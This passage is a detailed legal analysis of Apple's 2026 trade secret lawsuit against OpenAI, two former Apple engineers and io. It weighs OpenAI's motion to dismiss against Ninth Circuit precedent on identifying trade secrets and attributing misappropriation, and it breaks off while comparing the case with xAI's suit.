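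Of the published messages, Liu's of March 5 is the most relevant to the disputed storage. The folder he mentions is on Box, a commercial storage service, and Daring Fireball says Box is almost certainly the service Apple means. But Liu was telling a colleague where to look and didn't say that he had opened the folder himself. Nobody in the published messages asked him to download anything from it. The messages also stop more than seven weeks before the last alleged download.

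OpenAI made a broader claim in its August 26 brief. According to iClarified, the brief said that Apple employees directed the downloads Apple describes, for Apple's benefit, and that Liu mentioned his continuing access to the network storage only after a colleague asked for help finding documents. Apple dates his "LOL" message about the storage to around February 9. OpenAI published no messages from between January 30 and February 13, so if a colleague's request prompted that message, the request is not among those published. OpenAI also points out that Liu was writing to an Apple employee when he mentioned his access. If OpenAI means the "LOL" message, that employee was Peng, whom Liu was recruiting for OpenAI, according to Apple.

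The published messages bear on what Liu thought he was allowed to do and how carefully Apple guarded its information, so Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI getting this wrong?* goes slightly too far in concluding that the published documents have no bearing on the trade secrets issue. But these messages are different from the ones Apple quotes in its complaint, and OpenAI could be right about every one of them without answering Apple's main accusation against Liu.

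### What the judge may consider

9to5Mac's *OpenAI asks for Apple's trade secrets lawsuit to be dismissed* reported that OpenAI relied on the same texts in its motion to dismiss. MacRumors' *Apple Fires Back at OpenAI's Bid to Toss Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reported that OpenAI also included a website listing Apple's code names and a copy of its interview guide. Apple objected that all three were "improper extrinsic evidence", meaning evidence from outside the complaint. Press reports do not give OpenAI's legal basis for asking the court to consider the texts.

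The general rule favours Apple. A judge who wants to rely on outside evidence must normally treat the motion as one for summary judgment, a later procedure in which both sides can submit evidence. Otherwise a defendant could choose the most helpful documents from its own files and win before the plaintiff had a chance to see the rest.

There are two exceptions. Under judicial notice, a judge can accept a fact that nobody could reasonably dispute because it is common knowledge or a reliable source confirms it. Under incorporation by reference, the judge can treat a document as part of the complaint if the plaintiff refers to it extensively or bases a claim on it. This stops a plaintiff from quoting only the parts of a document that help its case.

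The Ninth Circuit limited both exceptions in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018). Investors had accused a drug company of misleading them about a study of its obesity drug, and the trial judge had dismissed the case after considering many documents the company supplied. The appeals court held that the judge was wrong to use some of them. A judge can take notice that a document exists without accepting that its contents are true. A document that merely supports a defence does not ordinarily become part of the complaint, and even a document that does become part of it cannot be used to settle a factual dispute against a plaintiff who has pleaded enough facts. The court worried that defendants would otherwise write their own version of events into the complaint.

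The texts meet that standard poorly. Apple doesn't quote or mention them in its complaint, and OpenAI offers them as an innocent explanation for Liu's conduct, a use *Khoja* warns against. Apple also argued that they explain "conduct the Complaint does not accuse", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI's bid to dismiss lawsuit*. It said a manager's question did not give Liu permission to raid a confidential repository. Even if the judge read and believed the texts, she or he would still have to address the downloads.

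The judge would probably also decline to consider the February emails, which MacRumors does not list among OpenAI's exhibits. Apple mentions its February letter in only one paragraph of the complaint, and none of its six claims depends on it.

OpenAI has a better argument for the interview guide. Apple quotes OpenAI's instructions to candidates at some length, and if those quotations come from the guide, OpenAI can fairly ask the judge to read the whole document. If the guide tells candidates not to bring confidential material, that would weaken Apple's suggestion that OpenAI did nothing to prevent disclosure, although it would not prove that interviewers followed the instruction. The judge could take judicial notice that the website lists certain code names, but not that the names are correct or that Tan learned them there.

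The Liu–Peng messages might be the strongest candidate. Apple quotes them repeatedly and bases much of its case against Liu on them, so OpenAI could ask the judge to consider the full conversation. That would help OpenAI if the surrounding messages make remarks such as "I still have another computer" look more innocent.

OpenAI can also avoid the problem by relying on the complaint itself. It tried to do this with Liu in its August 26 brief. According to iClarified, OpenAI wrote that Apple itself had alleged that Liu's login still worked, that Apple asked him for help, and that its employees used his credentials to download documents. Apple does say in the July complaint that Liu still had access because of a bug, but the complaint contains neither of the other two allegations. Apple later acknowledged that colleagues asked Liu questions, but that acknowledgement is not part of the complaint.

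The approach works better when OpenAI points to gaps in Apple's account. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple's trade secret theft lawsuit tossed* quotes OpenAI's argument that a judge may draw reasonable inferences from the alleged facts but may not use speculation to supply "the missing act of misappropriation". Asking a candidate to bring parts, for example, does not establish that anyone received a secret. OpenAI can make this point without an exhibit. Apple answers that the judge must draw reasonable inferences in its favour, and can infer that Tan obtained confidential information from the candidate who downloaded project files just before an interview.

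MacRumors reported that Apple also pointed to OpenAI's statement that its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct was "at least equally plausible". Under *Starr*, an equally plausible innocent explanation is not enough for a dismissal.

If the judge accepts Apple's longer complaint, the same limits will apply to any new motion to dismiss, but OpenAI may be able to rely on more documents because Apple has added more evidence. The limits do not apply to Apple's request for an injunction, where the judge can consider the texts and the February emails alongside Roffman's declaration.

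## First question: has Apple identified a trade secret?

OpenAI's lawyers filed the motion to dismiss late on August 5 for all five defendants. According to Claims Journal, they borrowed Apple's phrase "rotten to its core" to describe the complaint, and accused Apple of suing without adequate investigation and quoting messages out of context. They wrote that Apple should not be able to use a "baseless and pretextual lawsuit" to make up for its trouble competing for talent. Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026) noted that the lawyers also mocked Apple's struggle to keep pace in AI.

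The legal argument is more conventional. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says Apple has not shown that it owns a protectable trade secret, has not described conduct that plausibly amounts to misappropriation, and has not plausibly alleged any injury or continuing harm. In a 21-page reply on August 26, OpenAI asked Davila to dismiss the case with prejudice.

OpenAI's argument about harm looks the weakest. The Ninth Circuit requires a plaintiff to prove that the misappropriation "caused or threatened damage". According to iClarified, OpenAI calls Apple's allegations of harm largely boilerplate. Apple does repeat almost the same paragraph about lost competitive advantage and the reduced value of its secrets against each defendant. But threatened damage is enough, and a judge who accepted that an engineer had taken secret files while designing hardware for a competitor could easily infer that threat.

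The argument about identification is more serious, because Apple cannot accuse anyone of taking a secret unless it can say what the secret is. Apple says the defendants withdrew their motion in late November, after it sent them a draft of its longer complaint. If the judge accepts the longer complaint, the defendants could make the same argument against it.

### Categories or secrets

MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reported OpenAI's basic argument that Apple never properly identified what information counts as a protectable secret. In its August 26 reply, quoted by 9to5Mac, OpenAI argued that Apple must "connect three propositions concerning the same information and the same Defendant". Apple has to say what the secret is, why it qualifies for protection, and how that defendant wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it. OpenAI says Apple never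 connects all three and offers only "vague categories and catch-alls", which, according to iClarified, include test data, component architecture and Apple's relationships with suppliers.

The examples come from Apple's five categories, but another large electronics company could copy most of the list into its own complaint with few changes. Apple also introduces each category with the word "include", which leaves it free to add more later.

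In at least one place, Apple describes the conduct well but doesn't connect it to a listed secret. OpenAI staff allegedly passed recruits the "Need to Know" document on departing employees. It describes Apple's security procedures, which none of the five categories clearly covers. The document may well be confidential under the IPA, but Apple has not explained why it would be a trade secret.

Apple answered in its brief that it had identified specific secrets, and cited cases in which judges accepted a similar level of detail. It accused OpenAI of reducing those secrets to "mere 'supplier relationships'" and then asking whether all such relationships are confidential. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's choice of examples, because Apple also lists, in the same category, its contract terms with suppliers and its strategies for qualifying them and allocating work among them. These descriptions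 are narrower, but they still identify only the kinds of information Apple has.

Apple also responds that describing its secrets in detail in a public filing would reveal them, MacRumors (2026) reported. Cult of Mac adds that Apple cited a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling and said such detail belongs in discovery. Apple is right that it should not have to publish its secrets, but it could have asked the court to seal a detailed description instead of describing them only in general terms. The plaintiffs in the two most important Ninth Circuit cases on this subject gave their fuller descriptions under seal.

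### What the Ninth Circuit requires

OpenAI's words closely follow a warning that Judge Ronald Gould gave in *InteliClear, LLC v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020). InteliClear had built a database system that brokerage firms use to keep accounts and settle trades, and had licensed it to ETC. As the licence was ending, ETC introduced its own system. The designer of InteliClear's system noticed that both systems had a table with the same unusual names in one column. ETC let forensic experts compare the systems, and the experts reported "abundant evidence" of identical elements.

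InteliClear sued, and its trade secret claims survived a motion to dismiss. The day after discovery began, ETC asked for summary judgment, arguing among other things that InteliClear had not identified its secrets. The trial judge agreed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the decision.

Gould wrote that a plaintiff must describe a secret precisely enough to separate it from what people in the trade already know. Catch-all phrases and lists of categories are not enough, because the defendant needs something concrete to rebut and a judge or jury usually lacks the expertise to supply missing details. InteliClear first described its secrets very generally, claiming the system's "unique design and concepts" and the logic by which its components interrelate. It then submitted a sealed declaration in which the designer named particular tables, columns, account identifiers and methods. Gould held that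 a reasonable jury could find this precise enough. The designer had said he might name more secrets later, but that did not defeat InteliClear's claim before any discovery had taken place.

The decision helps OpenAI less than its language suggests. It sets out what a plaintiff must do to get past summary judgment, when the court considers evidence. InteliClear also had to identify only one secret with enough precision, so Apple could survive the motion even if four of its categories are vague, as long as it described one secret in the fifth well enough. But a long list alone would not help Apple. Gould quoted an earlier ruling that "it's not the volume, it's the particularity that matters". OpenAI could use that line against a list of 481 alleged secrets if the entries are vague.

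Judge Anthony Johnstone addressed when a plaintiff must identify its trade secrets in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025), almost certainly the ruling Apple cited. Quintara and Ruifeng, two Californian companies that analyse DNA sequences, fell out in 2019. Quintara alleged that Ruifeng locked it out of its office, took its equipment and hired its employees. It claimed nine trade secrets, including a marketing plan, a customer database and software code, and described each in a few sentences at most. The trial judge ordered it to number the secrets and list the elements of each one, as in a patent. Quintara filed a longer description under seal that listed eleven secrets. The judge struck out nine of them as too vague.

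The Ninth Circuit held that he had gone too far. Johnstone wrote that the DTSA does not require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with particularity from the start. A plaintiff must eventually do so, but whether it has succeeded is a question of fact, usually for summary judgment or trial. Johnstone also recognised that a plaintiff may have good commercial reasons not to be too specific early on, since a precise description can show a rival where the valuable secrets are.

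Lawyers disagree about how far the decision goes. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Relaxes Pleading Standard for DTSA Claims* interprets it to mean that a complaint need not describe trade secrets with particularity. A lawyer quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says District Court Abused Its Discretion* (2025) suggested that it may be limited to a judge's power to strike out secrets as a punishment during discovery. The narrower reading describes the ruling more accurately, because nobody in the appeal asked the court to dismiss a complaint for vagueness. But the court's reasoning favours Apple, because a judge can hardly settle precision on a motion to dismiss if it is a question of fact.

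The plausibility standard still applies, so Apple has to allege enough to support a reasonable inference that at least one secret exists. In *Vendavo v. Price f(x)* (2018), a judge in the same federal district dismissed a software company's complaint because it described types of information that can qualify as trade secrets without saying which secrets the defendant had taken. *Quintara* makes such a dismissal harder to defend, but a judge could still dismiss a complaint that listed only categories.

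### What Apple gains by suing under federal law

California is stricter about timing. Under section 2019.210 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff must identify a trade secret with "reasonable particularity" before starting discovery on it. The rule limits access to the defendant's files but does not govern what a complaint must contain. Its main purpose is to stop a company from reading a rival's documents and then claiming whatever it finds as its own secret.

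Many federal judges in California had applied much the same rule to DTSA claims, according to Foley & Lardner's *Federal Trade Secret Plaintiffs Are Not Required to Identify Their Trade Secrets*. Some lawyers thought *InteliClear* had made it part of federal law. WilmerHale took that view in *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020), but *Quintara* has since superseded it. The state rule does not apply to a plaintiff who sues for misappropriation only under the DTSA, as Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Important Decision Concerning Identification of Trade Secrets* (2025) explains.

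Apple made no claim under California's own trade secrets act, so it could seek OpenAI's documents without first satisfying section 2019.210. But that choice means Apple may have to take its contract claims to state court if the DTSA claims fail. OpenAI says Apple did not respond to this point in its brief.

In practice, the advantage may be small. Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025) emphasises that trial judges can still manage when and how each side reveals its secrets. Davila could order Apple to provide a precise list before Apple sees sensitive files. OpenAI's lawyers asked for one in July, and Apple gave them a list of 104 alleged secrets on August 3.

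OpenAI therefore had the list two days before it filed its motion. This doesn't defeat the motion, because the judge has to assess the complaint and the list is not part of it. But the list makes OpenAI's request for a dismissal with prejudice seem harder to justify. Judges generally refuse a plaintiff another chance when they think a corrected complaint would be no better, and Apple had more detail to add.

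### Three of the alleged secrets

The complaint is uneven, and some of Apple's examples would survive a challenge much more easily than others.

**The circuit-board presentation** is Apple's best example. Apple identifies one file on one subject, says Liu took it, and describes its contents down to the faults each testing machine can detect. Apple says the presentation reflects years of testing experience.

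Apple does not say which parts are unknown to the rest of the industry. Every electronics manufacturer tests its circuit boards, and the companies that sell testing machines advertise what those machines can find. Apple also doesn't name the product the boards were for. It says many of the files Liu downloaded carried confidentiality labels but doesn't say whether this one did.

At summary judgment, Apple would probably have to point to particular test steps, results or combinations of equipment. Gould warned that a plaintiff cannot just refer to a mass of documents and leave the court to search them for the secrets. On a motion to dismiss, though, a judge could reasonably infer that Apple's internal guide to interpreting its own test data contains something competitors don't know. This example would probably be enough to defeat the identification argument in the claim against Liu.

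Apple alleges that OpenAI had one of Apple's partners carry out a multi-step metal-finishing process that the partner's contract reserves for Apple. This allegation connects a particular secret to a particular use, which OpenAI says Apple never does.

But Apple doesn't identify the metal, the finish, the product or any of the steps. Many manufacturers polish, blast and anodise metal. Apple's allegation is as if the pottery firm in the earlier example said that its glaze depends on a secret sequence, without mentioning that the sequence consists of kiln temperatures.

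The appearance of a finished iPhone is not secret either. Gould noted that anything a passer-by can see at a glance is hard to call a trade secret, and a competitor may lawfully buy the phone and try to work out how Apple made it. Apple says specifically that reverse engineering would not reveal its component technologies or testing methods, but for metal finishing it relies on general statements that nobody can readily discover its secrets by proper means.

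A judge could go either way, but Apple has the better argument at this stage. A contract that reserves a process for one customer suggests that the process has value and is not common knowledge. If OpenAI did order the work, it knows which process Apple means and can prepare a defence. A judge who wanted more detail could let Apple add it under seal.

**"Systems-level integration knowledge"** is Apple's term for how it coordinates and manages its network of suppliers, vendors and internal teams. The law allows a company to claim a combination of familiar elements as a secret. InteliClear, for example, was able to argue that it had combined familiar database elements in a way nobody else had.

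InteliClear's designer eventually named the elements, but Apple mentions no method, schedule, document or rule for making decisions, and does not link this knowledge to any particular incident. It is hard to tell the alleged secret from the ordinary experience of a good operations manager. That distinction is essential because Tan and others may take their general skill to a new employer.

Gould discussed a Seventh Circuit case, *IDX v. Epic*, in which the plaintiff described its software over 43 pages. The court rejected the description because it effectively treated everything about the software as secret. Apple describes its supply chain in only a few sentences, and similarly treats effectively all of it as secret. This allegation would probably fail on its own.

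But Apple relies on all five categories in each of its four trade secret claims, so a judge who found one good example in a claim could let the whole claim proceed and leave the vaguer examples for later. *Quintara* encourages judges to do that. Apple would then have to define its integration knowledge properly or risk losing that part of the case at summary judgment.

### Whether Apple kept its information secret

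Even a precisely described process is not a trade secret unless the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Besides the contracts, training and building controls already mentioned, Apple says it requires escorts for visitors without badges, uses a special process to ship prototypes, and makes suppliers track confidential material through to the disposal of scrap. Employees must use a permission system to access its network storage, and the system is supposed to end their access when they leave.

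OpenAI answers that Apple's actual practice is much looser. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI claims that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work and did not properly cut off their access when they left. OpenAI's August post called leftover access "a common issue with Apple". Its reply brief argued that the facts about Liu's login alone required the judge to dismiss the trade secret claims.

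That asks too much of Apple, because the DTSA requires reasonable measures, and a company can take them and still have a lapse. In *InteliClear*, Gould treated confidentiality agreements as reasonable steps and noted that a company does not lose a secret by sharing it in confidence with employees or licensees. Apple blames Liu's access on a rare bug that it has since fixed, and the judge has to accept that explanation on a motion to dismiss. A faulty login to a cloud repository is also weak evidence of whether Apple protected the finishing process, which it guards mainly through a contract with its partner.

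OpenAI would have a better argument later in the case if it could prove that Apple knew many former employees kept access and did little about it. The messages OpenAI published offer some evidence of this for iCloud. Liu told his former colleague that one iCloud folder contained mainly files other people had shared with him, and that other folders held notes he had made himself. The colleague was copying work files from the account and seemed untroubled to find them there. This suggests that at least some Apple staff kept work material in personal accounts, but not that Apple encouraged it. Apple says Liu's disputed downloads came from a different system.

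Apple may also have to explain to a jury why, with such elaborate security, it did not pursue Liu's missing laptop sooner. By its own account, he ignored its questions about his devices in January, yet it did not recover the laptop until after it sued in July.

Before publishing Liu's messages, OpenAI blacked out the project details and explained that it had removed "Apple confidential information". That doesn't mean OpenAI conceded that the details are trade secrets, since information can be confidential without being a trade secret. But the redactions will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that Apple failed to keep such information confidential.

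## Second question: is each defendant plausibly accused of misusing a secret?

Even if the circuit-board presentation is a trade secret, Apple still has to allege plausibly who misappropriated it. The defendants argued in August that the complaint does not plausibly accuse any of them. Their arguments are weak for Liu, strong for io, and in between for Tan and OpenAI.

### Acquisition, disclosure and use

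The DTSA's three forms of misappropriation differ in the knowledge they require. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation, even if the person never uses it, when the person knows or has reason to know that it was obtained by improper means.

Disclosing or using a trade secret without the owner's consent is misappropriation if the person obtained the secret improperly or had reason to know that somebody else had. It is also misappropriation if the person learned the secret under a duty to protect it, a rule that covers most of what former employees remember. Tan learned many of Apple's secrets lawfully over 24 years, and taking a job with a competitor did not make that knowledge improper. He would misappropriate a secret if he told OpenAI's engineers about an unreleased Apple product or used Apple's test results to design an OpenAI product.

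People can also acquire a secret by accident. Having it is not wrong, but they generally become liable if they use or disclose it after realising what it is. TechTimes' *OpenAI Turns Apple's iCloud Policy Into Trade Secrets Defense* (2026) cites reporting by The Information, based on accounts from more than six former Apple employees, that files shared through iCloud Drive links kept synchronising to personal devices after people left. In a passage of the motion quoted by Axios, OpenAI argued that Apple could not turn the results of its own policies into evidence of theft by people who were "not aware of their latent access". That is a good defence for somebody who never opens the files, but it doesn't fit Liu, who allegedly told Peng that he had found the access and thought it was funny.

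### Liu's downloads

OpenAI described Liu as a helpful former colleague, and Apple answered that this account did not cover the downloads. In a brief quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple said OpenAI had cited "nothing suggesting that anyone at Apple knew of or approved such conduct". OpenAI replied that Apple employees had directed the downloads.

That reply contradicts the complaint rather than showing a gap in it. Apple alleges that Liu discovered the access himself, chose the files, and sent links to a colleague he was recruiting. If someone with the authority to do so had asked him to fetch those files, Apple would have consented and its claim over them would fail, but a judge cannot assume on a motion to dismiss that anyone did.

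OpenAI also stresses that Liu used his own login, which still worked, but a working login is not the same as permission. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of a recruiter who had left the search firm Korn/Ferry and was setting up a competitor. Former colleagues working with him had used his old assistant's password to download Korn/Ferry's lists of candidates. OpenAI could point out that Korn/Ferry had cancelled the former employees' own logins, whereas Apple had failed to cancel Liu's. But Apple also alleges that, after leaving the company, Liu used Peng's work computer while she still worked there, which is much closer to the facts of *Nosal*.

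Peng's alleged updates to Liu are a separate problem for OpenAI, because the information was going from Apple to Liu and so cannot be explained as Liu helping former colleagues. Liu knew that Peng owed Apple the same duty of secrecy he himself had owed as an employee, and encouraging someone to break that duty is an improper means of acquiring a secret.

The July complaint is much weaker on what Liu did with the files at OpenAI. That weakness should not defeat the claim against him, because acquisition is enough. His is the most likely of the four trade secret claims to survive.

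### Tan's interviews

OpenAI says Tan recruited in the same way as the rest of the industry. According to iClarified, OpenAI described his request for "shipped" parts in its reply brief as a common and innocuous way for applicants to discuss their earlier work. If the parts came from products already on sale, they reveal little that a competitor could not learn lawfully, for example by buying an iPhone and taking out the battery.

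Apple responded that Tan "did not ask candidates to bring parts anyone can buy" and that nobody needs a show-and-tell session for products in the public domain. The second point is unconvincing, because an engineer can explain a circuit board more easily with the board in her hand, even if the phone is on sale everywhere. The first is stronger. None of the messages quoted in the complaint contain the word "shipped", so OpenAI needs another document to show that Tan meant shipped parts. OpenAI's instructions to candidates also mentioned "prototypes" and "CAD/design artifacts" (computer design files), which nobody can buy in a shop. But Apple attributes those instructions to OpenAI, not to Tan personally.

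OpenAI has a stronger argument about what happened next. In its reply brief, quoted by 9to5Mac, it complained that in Apple's account "Pre-interview downloading becomes assumed disclosure during the interview", and that a question about a project becomes the receipt of a secret. Asking for a secret without getting it is at most an attempt. Apple cites the federal criminal statute on trade secret theft, which punishes attempts, but the DTSA lets an owner sue only over a secret that somebody has misappropriated, though a court can also restrain threatened misappropriation.

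The judge therefore has to decide whether it is reasonable to infer that a candidate answered. That inference is probably reasonable for the candidate who captured and downloaded project files a few hours before Tan asked about the same project, because people preparing for an interview usually intend to use what they have prepared. The story of the candidate who "fumbled" Tan's questions suggests that Tan was asking about an unreleased product, but it may also mean that Tan learned nothing from him.

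Tan's use of code names helps Apple less than its prominence in the complaint suggests. When Apple describes its trade secrets, it presents code names as a way to protect product designs, not as secrets themselves. Tan's use of a code name could still show that someone had leaked information if Apple adopted the name after he left in early 2024, but Apple doesn't say when it adopted the names he used. OpenAI's exhibit listing Apple code names from a public website suggests he could have learned them there.

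On the July allegations, the claim against Tan would probably survive, but mainly because of that one candidate. Apple's proposed new complaint would strengthen the claim considerably by alleging that Tan copied his work laptop and later put Apple's manufacturing costs into presentations about the defendants' own device. Apple would then not need a judge to infer anything about what candidates told him.

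### When an employee's act is also the company's

An employer is generally responsible for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did not order them. What employees learn on the job can also count as the company's knowledge. But judges have been cautious about applying these rules to recruits who take a former employer's files, since they may do so for their own reasons.

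Davila ruled on a similar issue in Apple's 2022 lawsuit against Rivos, a chip start-up. Apple alleged that dozens of its former engineers had taken gigabytes of chip designs with them. According to TechTimes, Davila held in August 2023 that Apple had identified its secrets well enough, and he let at least part of the case against individuals continue. He dismissed the trade secret claims against Rivos itself because Apple had not sufficiently explained how the individuals' misconduct could be attributed to the company. The case settled in early 2024. TechTimes says OpenAI is now making the same argument about attribution.

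Commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, similarly concludes from xAI's failed suit against OpenAI that a plaintiff has to show wrongdoing by the hiring company itself, not just misconduct by its recruits before they joined.

Apple says it has alleged OpenAI's "own independent conduct". But its best evidence that secrets were taken and its best link to OpenAI concern different people. Liu was an OpenAI hardware engineer when he allegedly took the files, so a judge could infer that he wanted them for his work. However, Apple mentions nobody senior to him in that part of its account. Apple accuses OpenAI employees of "celebrating" the access and doing nothing to stop it, yet the only OpenAI employee it describes celebrating is Liu.

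Tan's conduct is much easier to link to OpenAI. He is its chief hardware officer and was interviewing people for jobs there, so a judge would have little reason to treat his questions as a private matter. It is less clear whether anyone revealed a secret in response. OpenAI argues that Apple never alleges anyone received a specific secret in an interview.

OpenAI also objects that "allegations concerning one person somehow become acquisition or use by another". That objection is fair if Apple is trying to make Tan liable for Liu's downloads. It is less persuasive as a defense of OpenAI itself, because a company can act only through people and may be responsible for what both of them did.

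Apple could also try to show use, which courts interpret broadly to include making a product with a secret and relying on one to speed up research. If OpenAI skipped an experiment because Apple's failure analysis showed it would not work, OpenAI would have used the analysis, even though no trace of it would appear in the finished device.

In the July complaint, Apple mostly asserts use in general terms. In all four trade secret claims, it accuses the defendant of "deploying Apple's institutional knowledge" in hardware development, which a judge would probably disregard as a conclusion. The later allegation that Liu ran Apple's designs in a circuit simulator at OpenAI is far more concrete. If the court lets Apple add that allegation, it would help connect Liu's downloads to his work for OpenAI.

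### The suppliers, io and the OpenAI Foundation

Attribution is largely not at issue in the metal-finishing allegation, because Apple says the company itself obtained the work. OpenAI instead objects to how Apple pleaded the allegation. Apple says the defendants misled its partner into thinking they had permission, and OpenAI argues that this is an accusation of fraud. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a plaintiff to plead fraud in detail, which in the Ninth Circuit means stating the who, what, when, where and how. Apple gives very few of these details.

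This may remove the deception from the case but leave the rest of the allegation. In *Vess v. Ciba-Geigy* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that when a claim does not depend on fraud, a judge should set aside the poorly pleaded fraud and decide whether the remaining facts are enough. Inducing a breach of a duty of secrecy is improper even without deception, and Apple would still allege that OpenAI had a partner perform secret work in breach of its contract, and that Tan and other former Apple executives knew about the restrictions.

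OpenAI might also say that it received finished metal and never used the process. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument under state law in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010). Intel had run software that, according to Silvaco, another company had built with Silvaco's stolen source code. Intel had never had the code, and the court compared it to a person who eats a pie without using the recipe. OpenAI allegedly went further than Intel by having its supplier use Apple's process, even though OpenAI's executives knew that the supplier had promised not to use it for anyone else.

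The allegation about the battery supplier is weaker because it concerns only the questions OpenAI asked. It is lawful to use the same suppliers as a competitor. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the risk comes from sharing suppliers without strict controls to prevent "trade secret cross contamination".

Apple's claim against io has more basic problems. MacRumors dates io's merger with OpenAI to July 2025, about six months before Liu left Apple. io could be liable for his downloads only if the court treated io and OpenAI as one company. The alter ego doctrine ordinarily makes an owner liable for the acts of a company it controls, but Apple would need it to make io liable for the acts of its owner's employee.

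Apple has a better argument about the finishing process, but its complaint is inconsistent about io's part in it. In one paragraph, Apple alleges that OpenAI acted "including through io". In the next, it alleges that OpenAI acted "on its own or with or through its partner io", which leaves open the possibility that io did nothing.

The OpenAI Foundation could make a similar objection. Apple describes no separate act by the Foundation and does not say which of the two OpenAI entities employs Liu and Tan. If OpenAI Group PBC is the company developing the device, losing the Foundation or io as a defendant would matter less to Apple than losing OpenAI Group PBC.

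### The contract claims

OpenAI reportedly argues that Davila should leave the contract claims to the state courts if the DTSA claims fail, as federal judges often do when they dismiss the federal claims early.

But the argument works only if all four DTSA claims fail. If the claim against Liu survived, Davila could keep both contract claims, including the one against Tan. Even if he declined to keep them, Apple could refile them in state court. Federal law stops the limitation period from running while such claims are in federal court and for 30 days after they are dismissed.

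The contract claims are also easier to plead than the trade secret claims. The IPA protects confidential information that may not qualify as a trade secret, and it requires departing employees to return Apple's property. Liu would have broken that promise by keeping a work laptop even if it had been empty. Apple's weak point is damage, which a contract claim in California requires, because Apple alleges little more than that it "has been damaged".

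OpenAI's explanation of the "Need to Know" document may help Apple here. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says Tan kept the document to help new hires comply with Apple's security procedures. That could answer the accusation that he taught people to avoid those procedures, but not the allegation that he broke a promise not to take documents containing Apple's proprietary information.

### Changing jobs and taking files

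California law protects much of the employee movement that Apple describes. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for limited or reasonable restraints. It struck down a clause that barred an accountant from serving certain clients for 18 months.

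Some employers elsewhere have gotten a similar result without a contract by relying on a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo executive out of his new job at Quaker for several months. The court reasoned that he could hardly do the job without using PepsiCo's plans. A California appeals court rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a lock maker tried to stop a sales executive from working for a competitor. The court objected that the doctrine would give the employer a non-compete agreement the employee had never signed.

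The DTSA forbids court orders that stop someone from taking a job or that conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work. Apple therefore cannot get Tan removed from OpenAI's hardware team merely because he knows a lot about the iPhone.

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told the San Francisco Examiner (*OpenAI preps for what could be another bitter battle*, 2026) that at least some of what Apple alleges is legal. Several allegations seem to describe legal conduct. OpenAI is allowed to hire hundreds of Apple's engineers, and to want them for the skills Apple taught them. Employees are generally free to withhold their next employer's name, refuse to sign a new document at an exit interview, and leave without two weeks' notice. Apple can still use some of this as evidence that people knew they had something to hide, but it is not misappropriation without a secret.

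In Inc.'s *Apple Made 1 Small Mistake in Its Massive Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Lemley said Apple's misdirected February email was embarrassing but unlikely to affect the case much. He was not predicting a dismissal, and said such questions of fact "don't provide a basis for dismissing the case".

Taking files is different because a promise to leave them behind does not restrain engineers from practising their profession. California courts strike down confidentiality clauses so broad that they shut a person out of a field, as an appeals court did in *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), but a ban on downloading a former employer's test data is far narrower.

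Memorised information is harder to deal with, because a secret remains a secret when an engineer has memorised it, yet engineers can't help taking their experience to a new job. OpenAI's "Technical Deep Dive" raises this problem. A candidate could describe how she chose between two kinds of component without revealing anything confidential, or she could reveal which one Apple had chosen for next year's phone. Apple argues that the level of detail OpenAI required made disclosure unavoidable, but without an account of what a candidate said, that argument comes close to the reasoning California rejected in *Whyte*.

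### Analysis: the strongest and weakest allegations

This ranking is an analysis of the July complaint and assumes that its factual allegations are true. It is not a court's assessment.

| Defendant | Strongest allegation | Weakest allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | He downloaded dozens of Apple's files while working for OpenAI. Acquisition alone is enough. | He used the files in OpenAI's hardware. Apple identifies no design or part that drew on them. |
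| Tan | He questioned a candidate about a project hours after the candidate had downloaded files on it. | He misappropriated a trade secret by sharing the exit document. It fits none of Apple's five categories clearly. |
| OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | OpenAI had Apple's partner carry out the finishing process, although its executives knew of the restrictions. | OpenAI questioned a battery supplier. Apple does not say that the supplier answered. |
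| io Products | It took part in obtaining the finishing work. | It gained unauthorised access to Apple's systems. The only such access Apple describes was by Liu, an OpenAI employee. |

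## How the defence compares with OpenAI's defence against xAI

OpenAI had used several of these arguments before, and they had worked. In September 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in the same federal district where Apple later filed. It accused OpenAI of hiring its staff to obtain secrets about Grok, xAI's chatbot. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 and again in June, the second time with prejudice. (Musk's suit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure, which he lost before a jury in May, is a different case.)

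### What xAI alleged

xAI concentrated on two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture. In July 2025, an OpenAI recruiter told Li over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that she was sending him a link, which xAI believed led to cloud storage. The next day, Li allegedly copied xAI's source code to a cloud account of his own. He later moved it to his laptop. xAI also alleged, on information and belief, that he had disclosed secrets in an interview presentation on July 13. OpenAI offered him a job, but he never worked there.

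xAI said Fraiture copied source code to a personal device on July 31, after accepting OpenAI's offer, and deleted it while he was still on xAI's payroll. He started at OpenAI on September 2.

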